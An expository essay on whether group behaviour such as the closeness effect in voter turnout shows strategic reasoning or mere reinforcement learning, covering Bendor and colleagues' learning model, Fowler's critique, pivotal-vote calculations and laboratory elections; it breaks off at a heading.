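# Inferring strategic reasoning from the group behaviour of learning agents

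## Strategic reasoning, reinforcement learning and the turnout game

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by forecasting what other agents will do. A bidder who guesses at rival bids reasons strategically, and so does a driver who avoids the motorway because they expect others to take it. Economists, political scientists and researchers who train artificial agents often want to know whether a group's members reason this way, but often the only evidence they have is what the group did. That evidence can mislead, because agents that learn from their own past rewards, without forecasting what others will do, can end up behaving as a group much as strategic agents would.

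The standard case is voter turnout, which tends to be higher when two sides are more evenly matched (the closeness effect). This looks like calculation, because a single vote is more likely to change the result of a tight race, so a citizen who weighs that chance has more reason to vote. Beliefs about closeness do seem to affect turnout, at least in Switzerland. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, found that turnout in Swiss referenda rose sharply straight after the release of a closer poll, with no difference in trend beforehand. The effect was largest where newspapers reported most on the polls. The introduction of polling also mattered more in municipalities whose politics are unlike the country's, where local impressions are a poor guide to the national race.

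The wider evidence on whether close elections raise turnout is more mixed. *What affects voter turnout*, a review of more than 130 articles from 2004 to 2013, rates the influence of closeness as "inconclusive at best", while Cancela and Geys (2016), who pooled 185 studies, found that closeness explains more in national elections than in subnational ones. Even where the effect does appear, voters may not be calculating their chance of changing the result. They may instead have learned over the years that voting after a tight poll tends to go well, or parties may be mobilising them. *Razor-Thin Mass Elections with High Turnout* (2024) models an election as a competition between the parties' schemes for mobilising voters. In this model, a party may prefer a close race because the chance of swinging it motivates supporters who would otherwise need costlier inducements.

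### What an agent uses when it chooses

Suppose a citizen did not vote and her side lost by one vote. Whether she votes next time depends on what she learns from that result, and four kinds of agent would learn different things from it.

A reinforcement learner uses only its own past payoffs. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that paid well and less likely to repeat those that paid badly. Its propensity for an action is its current probability of taking that action. If staying at home ends in a disappointing loss, the learner's propensity to vote rises by the same amount whether its side lost narrowly or by ten thousand votes.

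A counterfactual learner also uses the payoffs that its unchosen actions would have brought. After a one-vote defeat, an agent that abstained would learn that its vote would have forced a tie, which pushes it strongly towards voting. After a defeat by ten thousand votes, the same agent would conclude that voting would have been wasted effort. Its behaviour is therefore quite sensitive to how close past elections were, although it forecasts nothing. This kind of learning is cognitively demanding. Dridi (2015) points out that an animal would need accurate hypotheses about actions it never tried, and that natural selection does not obviously favour counterfactual learning over plain reinforcement.

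A belief learner predicts what others will do from what they did before. It would use past turnout on both sides to estimate the likely count, then vote if its own vote seemed worth the cost. The last kind of agent doesn't need a history, because it predicts what others will do from their incentives and reasoning. Even in the very first election, it could use the size of each camp and the cost of voting to work out who would find it worthwhile to vote, and then decide whether to vote itself.

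Only the belief learner and the agent that forecasts from incentives reason strategically, because only they bring a forecast of other agents to the choice. That is a definition, and some authors draw the line higher. For Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, strategic sophistication is the attempt to predict others' decisions "taking their incentives into account", which a belief learner does not do. They note that players who can watch one another's past decisions can usually avoid having to model one another at all. To remove that shortcut they gave their subjects 18 different games, with changing partners and no feedback until the end. (Crawford's own later lecture, *Strategic Thinking* (2024), uses the looser wording: people's attempts to predict others' decisions in games.)

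The same experiment shows that even individual choices can be a poor guide to reasoning. The payoffs were hidden on a screen, and the software recorded which ones each subject looked up. Based on decisions alone, Costa-Gomes and colleagues classified more than 70 per cent of subjects as strategic. When they added the record of look-ups, nearly half the subjects fitted best as "Naïve", a type that treats every move by the partner as equally likely and ignores the partner's incentives. Many of the choices were compatible with more than one way of arriving at them.

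### Training by reward does not settle the matter

The phrase "reinforcement learning" has two uses. In the sense above, a reinforcement learner is an agent that chooses in a certain way. In artificial intelligence, reinforcement learning is a training method that adjusts the parameters of a neural network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. This training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Such a policy can contain a model of other agents if having one earned reward during training.

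Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for such models in a cooperative cooking game. They trained a network with memory alongside partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve. The network decided which of these two jobs its partner did. It earned reward for soups delivered and, early in training, for steps towards a soup such as putting onions in the pot, but never for modelling its partner. After training, the researchers used simple linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the network's memory, and the predictions became more accurate as an episode went on. When they swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the network reassigned the work and output recovered.

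How much information the network held about its partners depended heavily on its circumstances. A version that met the same variety of partners but could not assign their jobs held much less, even less than a version trained with only one partner. So reward training can produce a model of others, but a modest change in the task can largely remove the need for one. Recording a partner's speed also falls short of predicting its next move.

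Competitive settings give a similar result. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Half of an agent's opponents were other learners, and half followed fixed rules drawn at random. The agents were not told which opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that were told the opponent's identity at the start, ended up in mutual defection. In a separate test, an agent trained against varied opponents moved towards the best response to each fixed opponent, the strategy that scores highest against it, within a single episode.

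Improvement within an episode does not establish that an agent is reasoning strategically. The agent might be forecasting its opponent, or it might be running something like trial and error in its memory, trying moves and keeping those that work. Weis and colleagues describe the trained policies as working like learning algorithms on a faster timescale. Which of the four kinds an agent is depends on what it does when it chooses, so knowing how it came about is not enough to classify it.

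### The turnout game

In the turnout game, citizens belong to one of two sides, each with a known favourite, and each citizen decides only whether to vote or stay at home. The side with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. *A Behavioral Model of Turnout* (Bendor, Diermeier and Ting, 2003) uses the payoffs that were by then standard in the field. Everyone on the winning side gets a benefit b, whether or not they voted, and everyone on the losing side gets 0. Anyone who voted also incurs a cost c, where b > c > 0.

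| | Own side wins | Own side loses |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | b − c | −c |
| Stays at home | b | 0 |

Whatever the result, then, a citizen would rather have stayed at home. The only reason to vote is the chance of changing the result, and a vote does that in just two situations. If the other citizens' votes are level, one more turns a coin toss into a certain win. If her side is one vote behind, hers turns a certain loss into a coin toss. In either case the vote is pivotal, and in either case it raises her chance of winning by one half, which is worth b/2. Writing p for the probability that one of these two situations holds, a strategic citizen votes if

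p × b/2 > c.

With b = 1 and c = 0.25, values that Bendor and colleagues use in many of their simulations, voting is worthwhile only if p exceeds one half. The citizen must think it more likely than not that everyone else's votes will tie or leave her side exactly one short. If c is more than half of b, voting is not worthwhile whatever she expects others to do.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A strategic calculus of voting*, use two tiny electorates to show what pulls people towards voting and towards abstaining. If there is one citizen on each side and c is less than b/2, each does better by voting whatever the other does. Both therefore vote and their votes cancel, so both would have been better off abstaining and leaving the result to the coin. If instead both citizens are on the same side and there is no opposition, one vote is enough to secure the win, and each would like the other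 to cast it. There is an equilibrium (a set of choices in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else) where one votes and the other does not. In another, when b = 1, each votes with probability 1 − 2c, which is half the time when c = 0.25. Larger elections combine the incentive to vote to beat the other side with the incentive to leave the voting to others on one's own side.

### The turnout paradox

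In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs pointed out that a citizen who cares only about the result of a large election should stay at home, because voting always takes some time or effort and the chance of casting the deciding vote is minute. Yet millions of people vote. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, state the problem in its modern form. Even when the expected result is a tie, the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters, and with any expected lead it shrinks exponentially.

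Palfrey and Rosenthal thought the simple argument was a fallacy because it assumes that everybody else votes and then concludes that nobody should. If nobody else voted, a lone voter would decide the election, so turnout and the chance of being pivotal have to be worked out together. They did this for citizens who know exactly how many people are on each side, and found equilibria with high turnout. In large electorates the equilibria seemed to come in two types, one with turnout close to zero and the other with turnout close to twice the minority's share of the electorate. For example, with a minority of 40 per cent, turnout in the second type is about 80 per cent.

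*Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (1985), by the same two authors, brought the paradox back. In its model, citizens are unsure of one another's preferences and costs, as real citizens surely are. In a large electorate, only people whose net cost of voting is negligible or negative then turn out.

One way to explain turnout is to add a sense of civic duty, which can make the net cost of voting negative. Duty probably explains some turnout, but as Palfrey and Rosenthal objected, a fixed sense of duty does not explain why more Americans vote in presidential years than in other years, or why contested races draw more voters than uncontested ones. Another explanation is that citizens misjudge the odds. Meir and Ghalme cite a large field experiment by Gerber and colleagues in which people substantially overestimated the chance of a narrow margin. Meir and Ghalme also use their own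 model to show that elections with high turnout and nearly equal votes can be stable if voters feel pivotal whenever a race looks tied, however many people are voting.

Theories of calculating voters explain variation in turnout much better than its level, as Bendor and colleagues grant even while proposing an alternative. These theories correctly predict that fewer people vote when voting is more burdensome or when one side is much larger. The second pattern, the closeness effect, is so important to the argument because defenders of these theories can cite it as a success even though the theories get the level badly wrong.

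### When a pattern counts as evidence

How strongly a pattern in a group's behaviour supports one theory depends on what the rival theory predicts. Suppose one theory says that the group's members forecast each other's behaviour, and the other says that they only learn from their own payoffs. By Bayes's rule, the odds of the first theory against the second after seeing the pattern equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the pattern if the members forecast divided by its probability if they only learn.

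Suppose the strategic and learning accounts start at even odds, and turnout is then found to rise in close contests. If this pattern has a probability of 0.9 under both accounts, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay even, although the strategic account predicted the pattern correctly. Seeing it in fifty more elections would not help, because each would again multiply the odds by 1. If the pattern instead had a probability of only 0.3 under the learning account, the ratio would be 3 and the odds would become three to one, or a 75 per cent chance that the members forecast each other, provided these are the only two explanations. There may be others. If door-knocking by the parties would also have produced the pattern with probability 0.9, the observation counts against the learning account but does not help distinguish strategic voting from the parties' efforts.

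Laboratory experiments show a similar overlap. Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, compared a reinforcement model and several belief models with the play of experimental subjects. The two families made qualitatively similar predictions, with play cycling around the equilibrium. Such cycles are therefore not grounds for concluding that players forecast one another, nor is their absence proof of simple reinforcement.

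Analysts tend to leave out how likely a group pattern would be if the agents learned by trial and error, without reasoning strategically. This is hard to estimate by intuition, because few people can guess what thousands of interacting learners will do. Analysts can instead run a null model, a simulated population that certainly lacks the ability in question, to see whether the pattern appears anyway. Bendor and colleagues built such a population for turnout. Their voters did not forecast anything, but they also turned out in greater numbers when the sides were evenly matched.

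## How trial-and-error learners turn out more in close contests

Bendor and colleagues built their null model by replacing the turnout game's strategic citizens with reinforcement learners, while keeping its benefit b for winning and cost c for voting. The three modellers later wrote a book with David Siegel that also treats candidates as reinforcement learners. In its announcement of the book, the Kellogg School of Management (2011) described the voters and candidates as performing "no heroic feats of computation".

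### The model

Each citizen has a propensity to vote, which is her probability of voting, and an aspiration level, which is the lowest payoff she counts as a success. Both carry over from one election to the next. After each election, she compares her payoff with her aspiration level. She becomes more likely to repeat what she did if the payoff was at least that high, and less likely if it fell short.

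The simulations use a rule that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller described in a 1955 book on learning. Let q be a person's propensity for the action she took, whether voting or staying at home. Let α be the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

After a success: new q = q + α(1 − q)

After a failure: new q = q − αq

If an action succeeds, her propensity q for it rises by α(1 − q), and if it fails, q falls by αq. There are only two actions, so her propensity for the other is always 1 − q.

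Her aspiration level follows her experience:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff

In the standard simulations λ is 0.95, so the aspiration level moves one twentieth of the way towards each new payoff. People gradually come to expect good payoffs if their side keeps winning and bad ones if it keeps losing.

The model also has two sources of randomness. Citizens are sometimes inattentive, so at each election a citizen has a 1 per cent chance of leaving her propensity unchanged and a separate 1 per cent chance of leaving her aspiration level unchanged. Each payoff includes a random shock of up to 0.1 in either direction, which differs between citizens and between elections.

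Without random shocks, the model's turnout could depend on its starting values. Suppose every Democrat began certain to vote, every Republican began certain to stay at home, and everyone's aspirations were low enough for any result to satisfy them. Every election would then repeat the first. A modeller could obtain almost any pattern of turnout by choosing the starting values, so the model would be no use as a null benchmark. Bendor and colleagues proved that with random shocks the population approaches the same long-run distribution of propensities and aspirations wherever it starts.

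These rules don't refer to the size of either side, the polls or the last count. Anyone can therefore read them and confirm that a citizen makes no forecasts, but this check isn't available for real voters.

### Two elections by hand

Suppose an electorate has 5,000 Democrats and 5,000 Republicans who are almost all apathetic, each with a propensity to vote of 0.01. Everyone has an aspiration level of 0.5, and b = 1, c = 0.25 and α = 0.1. About 50 people on each side will vote in the first election. Suppose the Democrats win by 50 votes to 49.

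Democrats receive about 1 if they stayed at home and about 0.75 if they voted. Republicans receive about 0 if they stayed at home and about −0.25 if they voted. The shocks are too small to move any of these payoffs across 0.5, so every winner is satisfied and every loser is dissatisfied, whether or not they voted.

| After the first election | Number | Outcome | New propensity to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
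| Democrats who voted | 50 | Success | 0.109 |
| Democrats who stayed at home | 4,950 | Success | 0.009 |
| Republicans who voted | 49 | Failure | 0.009 |
| Republicans who stayed at home | 4,951 | Failure | 0.109 |

Most of the change in turnout comes from the Republicans who stayed at home. The defeat cuts their propensity to stay at home by a tenth, from 0.99 to 0.891, which raises their propensity to vote to 0.109. The Democrats who stayed at home are pleased with that choice, but they were already almost certain to make it, so their propensity to vote falls by only 0.001. Leaving aside the few inattentive citizens, the Republicans can expect about 540 votes at the next election (4,951 × 0.109 + 49 × 0.009) and the Democrats about 50.

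The Republicans therefore win the second election easily. Aspirations have moved by less than 0.05, so again all the winners are satisfied and all the losers dissatisfied. Among the Democrats who stayed at home, nearly the whole side, the propensity to vote now jumps to about 0.108. Among the Republicans, it rises to about 0.198 for the 540 or so who voted and slips to about 0.098 for the 4,460 who did not, and these changes almost exactly cancel out. Each side can expect about 540 votes at the third election.

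Turnout has risen from 1 per cent to almost 11 per cent in two elections, and a landslide has turned into a dead heat. This happened only because people who had stayed at home were disappointed and became more likely to vote, a process Bendor and colleagues call loser-driven mobilisation. Someone following the results in a newspaper might think instead that the Republicans had organised after their narrow defeat and that the Democrats had then responded.

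If everyone on a side is satisfied, the side's average propensity to vote does not change, because the increases among those who voted offset the decreases among those who did not. If everyone on a side is dissatisfied, a citizen's propensity to vote, v, changes on average by α(1 − 2v), which is positive when v is below one half and negative when it is above. Defeats therefore push turnout towards 50 per cent, whether it starts below or above that level.

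In the simulations, turnout settles at about 50 per cent even with 500,000 citizens on each side, where the chance of casting a pivotal vote is tiny. Turnout was also about 50 per cent when Bendor and colleagues ran 5,000 citizens against 5,001. This test checked whether the learners had simply found an equilibrium of the game, since everybody voting is an equilibrium when the sides are exactly equal but not when they differ by one. Turnout can also rise quickly. In one version, aspirations began so low that even defeat satisfied everyone, and with a learning rate of 0.4 almost half the citizens were voting by the sixth election.

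### What happens when one side is larger

To test whether these learners turn out more in close contests, Bendor and colleagues made the sides unequal in size and recorded average turnout after 1,000 elections. The last column below weights each side's turnout by its size.

| Majority | Minority | Majority turnout | Minority turnout | Overall turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 4,500 | 41.4% | 49.4% | 45% |
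| 6,000 | 4,000 | 32.5% | 47.0% | 38% |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 21.0% | 44.4% | 28% |

Overall turnout falls from about 50 per cent when the sides are equal to 28 per cent when one side has 70 per cent of the electorate. This is the closeness effect, and it appears even though the citizens don't know whether a contest is close. The table also shows an underdog effect, in which the smaller side votes at a higher rate than the larger. With 7,000 citizens against 3,000, a member of the minority is more than twice as likely to vote as a member of the majority.

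Members of the majority become less likely to vote because they win most of the elections, which raises their aspirations. If a citizen starts with an aspiration level of 0.5 and her side wins 14 times in a row while she stays at home, her aspiration level ends up just above 0.75. From then on, a win after voting, which is worth about 0.75, falls short of her aspiration more often than not. Only a win when she stays at home reliably meets it. Voting therefore tends to count as a failure whether her side wins or loses, and her propensity to vote declines.

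Members of the minority get used to losing. When a citizen's aspiration level falls to 0, losing without voting satisfies her about half the time, and below −0.1 it always does. Losing after voting still tends to disappoint her, because voting lowers her payoff further. So the minority's turnout falls too, though by much less.

Bendor and colleagues call the minority's higher turnout intriguing but do not pursue its cause. A likely cause is that the majority begins to lose elections when most of its members stay home, and these defeats bring them out again only until their side is winning again. This would keep the two vote totals close, and a smaller side can match a larger one only by voting at a higher rate.

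The closeness effect in this model depends on aspirations that change. Bendor and colleagues show that if aspirations stayed between the payoffs for losing and winning, being outnumbered would not by itself reduce turnout. They consider a lone Republican in a district full of Democrats. She loses every time, so she is disappointed whether she votes or abstains, and her probability of voting keeps moving towards one half. The Democrats are satisfied whether they vote or abstain, so they carry on as before. An analyst whose null model fixed aspirations at 0.5 would therefore probably find no closeness effect, and might wrongly conclude that it takes strategic reasoning to produce one. When a null model fails to produce a pattern, that rules out only the kind of learner in the model.

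The learners reproduce several other patterns that people might attribute to calculation. Turnout falls from 49.8 per cent when the cost of voting is 0.05 to about 42 per cent when it is 0.8. Turnout also falls as the electorate grows, most steeply below about 100 citizens. In a committee, a single vote often changes the result, and the learner who casts that vote gets the better payoff without having foreseen it.

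In the most striking case, voting costs the Democrats 0.4 and the Republicans only 0.1. Democratic turnout drops to between 10 and 13 per cent, as expected. But Republican turnout also falls below its usual level, even though the cost of voting is lower than usual for Republicans. They vote less just because they have been winning without voting, but they appear to have noticed that their opponents are giving up.

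The learners' responses differ in size from those of strategic citizens. No strategic citizen would vote at a cost of 0.8, because it exceeds b/2, but about 42 per cent of the learners do. If a sense of duty lowers the net cost to −0.25, every strategic citizen would vote, but only about 75 per cent of the learners do. If winning is also worthless to the learners, their turnout rises to about 80 per cent. Learners who care about the result can be disappointed after voting, which makes them less likely to vote again.

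### The final margin as a measure of closeness

The simulated elections show that the margin in the final count can be a misleading measure of closeness. Studies of real elections may rely on it because most cannot set the sizes of the two sides. Multiplying each side's size by its average turnout gives the votes it would typically receive.

| Sides | Gap between the sides, as a share of all citizens | Votes | Gap as a share of votes cast |
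|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 and 4,500 | 10% | 2,277 to 2,223 | 1.2% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 20% | 1,950 to 1,880 | 1.8% |
| 7,000 and 3,000 | 40% | 1,470 to 1,332 | 4.9% |

All three contests look close from the vote totals alone. In the last one, the majority has more than twice as many supporters as the minority but wins only 52.5 per cent of the vote, because the minority's supporters turn out at a much higher rate. These margins are averages over 1,000 simulations, so individual elections can be much more lopsided, with landslides for one side offsetting landslides for the other.

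The margin is partly a product of turnout, which it is supposed to explain. Whenever the smaller side votes at a higher rate, the final count understates the imbalance between the two sides' numbers of supporters, whether the voters are strategic, habitual or brought to the polls by party workers.

Measuring closeness by the margin in votes also distorts estimates of how strongly closeness affects turnout. Between the first and last rows, overall turnout falls by 17 percentage points while the true gap between the sides grows by 30 points, so turnout falls by about 0.6 points for each point of the gap. The margin in votes grows by only 3.7 points, so an analyst who relied on it would estimate that turnout falls by about 4.6 points for each point of margin, which is about eight times as steep.

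A better measure of closeness is one that turnout cannot affect. In an experiment or a simulation, the researcher can fix the sizes of the two sides. In real elections, researchers can use party registration or polls taken before the vote, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with polls in Switzerland. A poll of all citizens is safer than a poll of likely voters, which already reflects some of the difference in turnout.

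### Fowler's objection to the learning rule

The figure of 50 per cent is somewhat suspect because it follows so neatly from the arithmetic. Fowler (2006), in *Habitual Voting and Behavioral Turnout*, argued that the rule for updating propensities is biased towards it. Suppose someone's propensity to vote and learning rate are both 0.1. If she votes and is satisfied, her propensity rises by 0.09. If she votes and is dissatisfied, it falls by only 0.01. To stay at 0.1, she would need nine failures for every success.

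She is unlikely to get them, because each success raises her aspiration level and makes the next success harder, while each failure does the opposite. Successes and failures therefore tend to even out. If they were equally likely, her propensity would rise on average from 0.1 to 0.14, and it would keep rising towards one half. A high propensity would fall for the same reason. Fowler calls this pull towards the middle "moderating feedback".

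In Fowler's alternative, a success raises the propensity for the chosen action by a fixed amount α and a failure lowers it by the same amount, except that the propensity cannot go above 1 or below 0. The rest of the model, including the aspirations, inattention and shocks, stays the same.

Under this fixed-step rule, each victory in the hand-worked example undoes much of the mobilisation that the previous defeat produced. After the 50–49 result, the chance of voting rises to 0.11 among the losing Republicans who stayed at home, almost as before, and their side wins the second election by about 545 votes to 5. But about 4,400 Republicans stay at home in that election and win, and their chance of voting falls from 0.11 back to 0.01, whereas under the original rule it fell by only about a hundredth. At the third election the Democrats can expect about 504 votes and the Republicans about 158,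 so turnout is below 7 per cent instead of almost 11.

Over 1,000 elections with equal sides, Fowler found that the choice of rule matters more as voting becomes more costly.

| Cost of voting (b = 1) | Turnout, original rule | Turnout, fixed-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 6% |

At the voting cost Bendor and colleagues used in most of their simulations, nearly half of the turnout depends on one assumption about how people learn. Fowler (2004), an earlier version of the article, confirms this by blending the two learning rules in varying proportions. With everything else held fixed, turnout is about 26 per cent with no moderating feedback and rises to about 50 per cent as the feedback approaches its strength in the original model.

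The objection is weaker against the claim that learners vote in large numbers. Even 26 per cent is high turnout for an electorate where a strategic citizen would almost never find voting worthwhile, and under the fixed-step rule turnout changes very little between 10,000 citizens and a million. If the cost of voting is 0.025, the fixed-step rule gives turnout of 49 per cent. Nobody knows the right cost, so the level of turnout alone cannot show which rule is better. How turnout responds to cost is a more useful guide, and here the original rule looks odd because about a third of its citizens still vote even when voting costs more than winning is worth.

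Bendor and colleagues anticipated the concern that their results might depend on one formula, so they proved several of them for a broad family of learning rules. The fixed-step rule belongs to that family in a weak sense, but the propositions about rising and falling turnout apply when every citizen's propensity is on the same side of one half. Fowler ran 100,000 simulations of the fixed-step rule with random settings, and none met that condition, so the general proofs of those propositions do not help much there.

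### Habitual voters

A model can match total turnout while getting the behaviour of individual voters quite wrong. Under the original rule, almost everyone ends up with a propensity to vote near one half and so becomes a casual voter, who votes in some elections and misses others. In Fowler's simulations with the standard settings, 98 per cent of propensities finished closer to 0.5 than to either 0 or 1.

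Real people are much more consistent. Fowler compared both rules with records from South Bend, Indiana, which show whether about 2,000 residents voted in each of six general elections between 1976 and 1984. To make the comparison fair, he adjusted the cost of voting in the model until average turnout matched the 49 per cent in the data. He then counted how many people voted in all six elections or in none.

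More than half of the South Bend residents did, compared with about 35 per cent under the fixed-step rule and 4 per cent under the original rule. If people tossed a fair coin before each election, the share would be about 3 per cent, so individual behaviour in the original model is hardly distinguishable from coin-tossing.

The fixed-step rule produces habits because satisfaction reinforces whatever a person already tends to do. Suppose a citizen has a propensity to vote of 0.8 and is always satisfied. Her propensity rises by 0.1 when she votes, which happens four times in five, and falls by 0.1 when she stays at home, so it rises by an average of 0.06 per election. Under the original rule, it rises by much less after she votes than it falls after she stays at home, and the average change is zero.

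Changing the settings does not fix the original rule either. Making people more inattentive does not help, since an inattentive citizen with a propensity of one half still has an even chance of voting. Faster learning pushes propensities towards 0 and 1, but they move back after the next disappointment. Fowler also drew 100,000 random combinations of settings for each rule and looked for the best match to South Bend. For general elections, the best version of the fixed-step rule had a mean squared error of 2,901, compared with 4,072 for the best version of the original. For primaries, the errors were 324 and 1,084.

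Consistent behaviour can have causes other than learning. A person's income, health or distance from a polling station may stay the same for years and keep her voting or not voting. The original model could account for this by giving citizens different costs, but its turnout responds so weakly to cost that this would probably do little. There is also independent evidence that voting itself has a lasting effect. *Is Voting Habit Forming?* (Coppock and Green, 2016) reports that earlier research on the whole supports the idea that when chance events push people towards or away from voting, the effect persists at later elections. One study it describes found lower turnout among Europeans whose first chance to vote was in a low-turnout European Parliament election than among those whose first chance was in a national election.

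*Dynamics of Voting Propensity* (Shikano and Kittel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which people decided repeatedly whether to vote, so that changes in propensity could be tested instead of inferred from survey data. The results were mixed, but they too favoured the fixed-step rule, which produces habitual voters and abstainers.

### Whether the closeness effect survives

If the fixed-step rule better describes how people learn, the next question is whether it also makes them vote more in close contests. Fowler's article does not answer this, because it varies the cost of voting and keeps the two sides equal. Shikano's simulations, in *The Emergence of Habitual Turnout Behavior from an Adaptive Learning Model*, are relevant but do not compare turnout between evenly and unevenly divided electorates. Under the fixed-step rule, the simulated contest tends to have two distinct phases,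 one-sided competition and a close race, which produce different types of voter. The speed of learning strongly affects the share of the time each phase takes up.

There is some reason to expect the closeness effect to survive. The aspiration rule is the same in both models, so members of a large majority should still get used to winning and find voting disappointing. The fixed-step rule also makes people respond more strongly to the cost of voting, which might lower the majority's turnout further. But turnout under the fixed-step rule depends on a balance between defeats, which lead people to vote, and victories, which lead them to abstain again. It is hard to guess how that balance would shift when one side wins most of the time.

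Running the simulation would be better than guessing. It would keep the standard settings but use the fixed-step rule instead of the original learning rule. It would also use the same three divisions of the electorate (5,500 to 4,500, 6,000 to 4,000 and 7,000 to 3,000), with an even split for comparison. Runs at a cost of 0.025 as well as 0.25 would be worthwhile, because at the lower cost turnout in the even split starts near one half and has room to fall. Each setting requires about ten billion individual updates. Most runs of that size took Bendor and colleagues 5 to 30 hours in 2003, and a current laptop would need far less.

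If turnout still fell as the sides became less equal, the closeness effect would be likely under two rather different accounts of learning, and observing it in real elections would be little evidence that voters predict what others will do. If turnout did not fall, observing the effect would be stronger evidence against fixed-step learning, the account that better matches the voting records from South Bend.

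## What strategic voters would do differently, and what voters do

Bendor and colleagues' simulations show how an electorate behaves when nobody forecasts. To judge whether real voters forecast, we also need to know what strategic citizens would do in the same elections, which depends on how likely a single vote is to affect the outcome.

### How often one vote matters

In the turnout game, the expected gain from voting is b/2 times the chance that the other citizens' votes leave one's side tied or one vote behind. That chance depends on how many of the others vote. A convenient starting assumption is that each of them votes with probability one half.

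In a contest of three against three, a citizen has two allies and three opponents, who can vote or stay at home in 32 equally likely combinations. Without her vote, the sides are tied in 10 of these, and her side is one vote behind in another 10. Her vote is therefore pivotal with probability 20/32, or 0.625, and the gain from casting it is 0.31b.

In a contest of five against one, a member of the larger side has four allies and one opponent. The sides are level in only 5 of the 32 combinations, and her side is one behind in 1. Her vote is therefore pivotal with probability 6/32, and the gain drops to 0.09b. If voting costs 0.25b, she votes in the even contest and stays at home in the uneven one, so her calculation produces the closeness effect.

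For sides of any sizes M and N, the same counting gives a short formula:

gain from voting = b × (M + N choose N) / 2^(M + N)

This is b times the chance that M + N tossed coins show exactly N heads.

| Sides | Chance of being pivotal | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.625 | 0.31b |
| 4 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.23b |
| 5 and 1 | 0.19 | 0.09b |
| 10 and 10 | 0.35 | 0.18b |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.016 | 0.008b |
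| 5,500 and 4,500 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²⁴ b |

With 5,000 citizens on each side, the gain is about one thirtieth of a cost of 0.25b, even though the sides are equal. With 5,500 against 4,500, it is practically zero. A single vote is more likely to change the result in actual elections than the last row suggests, because nobody knows the two sides' support exactly. *What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate by Mulligan and Hunter that about one vote in 100,000 in US congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in elections to state legislatures, went to a candidate who tied or won by exactly one vote.

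The table shows how the incentive to vote changes with the size and balance of the sides when everyone else's turnout is fixed at one half. Because that turnout is fixed, the figures are not equilibria. If all six citizens in the five-against-one contest followed the table and stayed at home, a coin toss would decide the election, and any one of them could then gain b/2 by voting.

### Where the two accounts agree and where they part

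Among both strategic citizens and reinforcement learners, turnout is higher when the two sides are closer in size, higher on the smaller side than on the larger, lower in bigger electorates, and lower when voting costs more.

For strategic citizens, three of the patterns follow from comparing the gain from voting with its cost. The underdog effect is less direct, because the formula gives members of both sides the same gain when turnout is one half. The effect appears once people adjust to each other, because members of the larger side have more allies who can vote in their place. In one equilibrium that Agranov and colleagues calculate, where voting costs a quarter of the prize, the two sides cast equal numbers of votes on average, so a side twice as large as its rival votes at half the rate.

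An observer who sees any of these four patterns has therefore learned little about which account is right. Five other observations are more useful.

| Observation | Strategic citizens | Reinforcement learners |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout in a large electorate when voting is costly | Close to zero, if citizens are unsure of one another's preferences and costs | A quarter to a half, depending on the learning rule |
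| A new poll, before any new result | Changes turnout at once | Changes nothing |
| What a citizen says she expects | Predicts whether she votes | Adds nothing to her past payoffs |
| Her own last payoff | Matters only if it changes her forecast | Makes her more or less likely to repeat what she did |
| The first election | Turnout depends on the sizes of the sides and the cost | Turnout depends only on starting propensities |

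Some of these contrasts are less sharp in practice. A reinforcement learner who has been through many elections could have acquired separate propensities for tight and lopsided polls, and she would then react to a new poll immediately. A belief learner complicates the fourth row because she uses the last count to predict the next one. Comparing people on the same side who saw the same count but acted differently avoids this problem. After a win, forecasters who voted and forecasters who abstained have the same information about everyone else. Reinforcement learners have had different experiences, so those who voted should become more likely to vote and those who abstained more likely to abstain.

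### Laboratory elections

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the size of each side, the cost of voting and the payoff for winning. Levine and Palfrey (2007), in *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, used this control to test the model in which citizens do not know one another's voting costs. Their electorates ranged from 3 to 51 people, split either almost evenly or about two to one. Each subject had a private cost of voting, which the experimenters redrew for every election.

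Turnout fell as the electorate grew, rose when the contest was expected to be close, and was higher on the smaller side, but the differences were modest. According to figures that Agranov and colleagues reproduce, turnout in electorates of nine was 48 per cent in the minority and 45 per cent in the majority when the sides were nearly even, and 44 and 40 per cent when they were not. That makes overall turnout roughly 46 per cent in the nearly even contests and 41 per cent in the others.

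Learners also produce all three of these patterns, so the experiment supports the strategic model but does little to distinguish it from the learning model. The level of turnout doesn't clearly distinguish them either. Levine and Palfrey found that people voted less than the equilibrium predicts in small electorates and more than it predicts in large ones. They explained both gaps by supposing that people respond to the gain from voting but make mistakes, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Such mistakes move turnout towards one half, as does disappointment under Bendor and colleagues' learning rule. Turnout above the equilibrium prediction could therefore come from strategic voters who make mistakes as easily as from learners.

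#### Asking people what they expect

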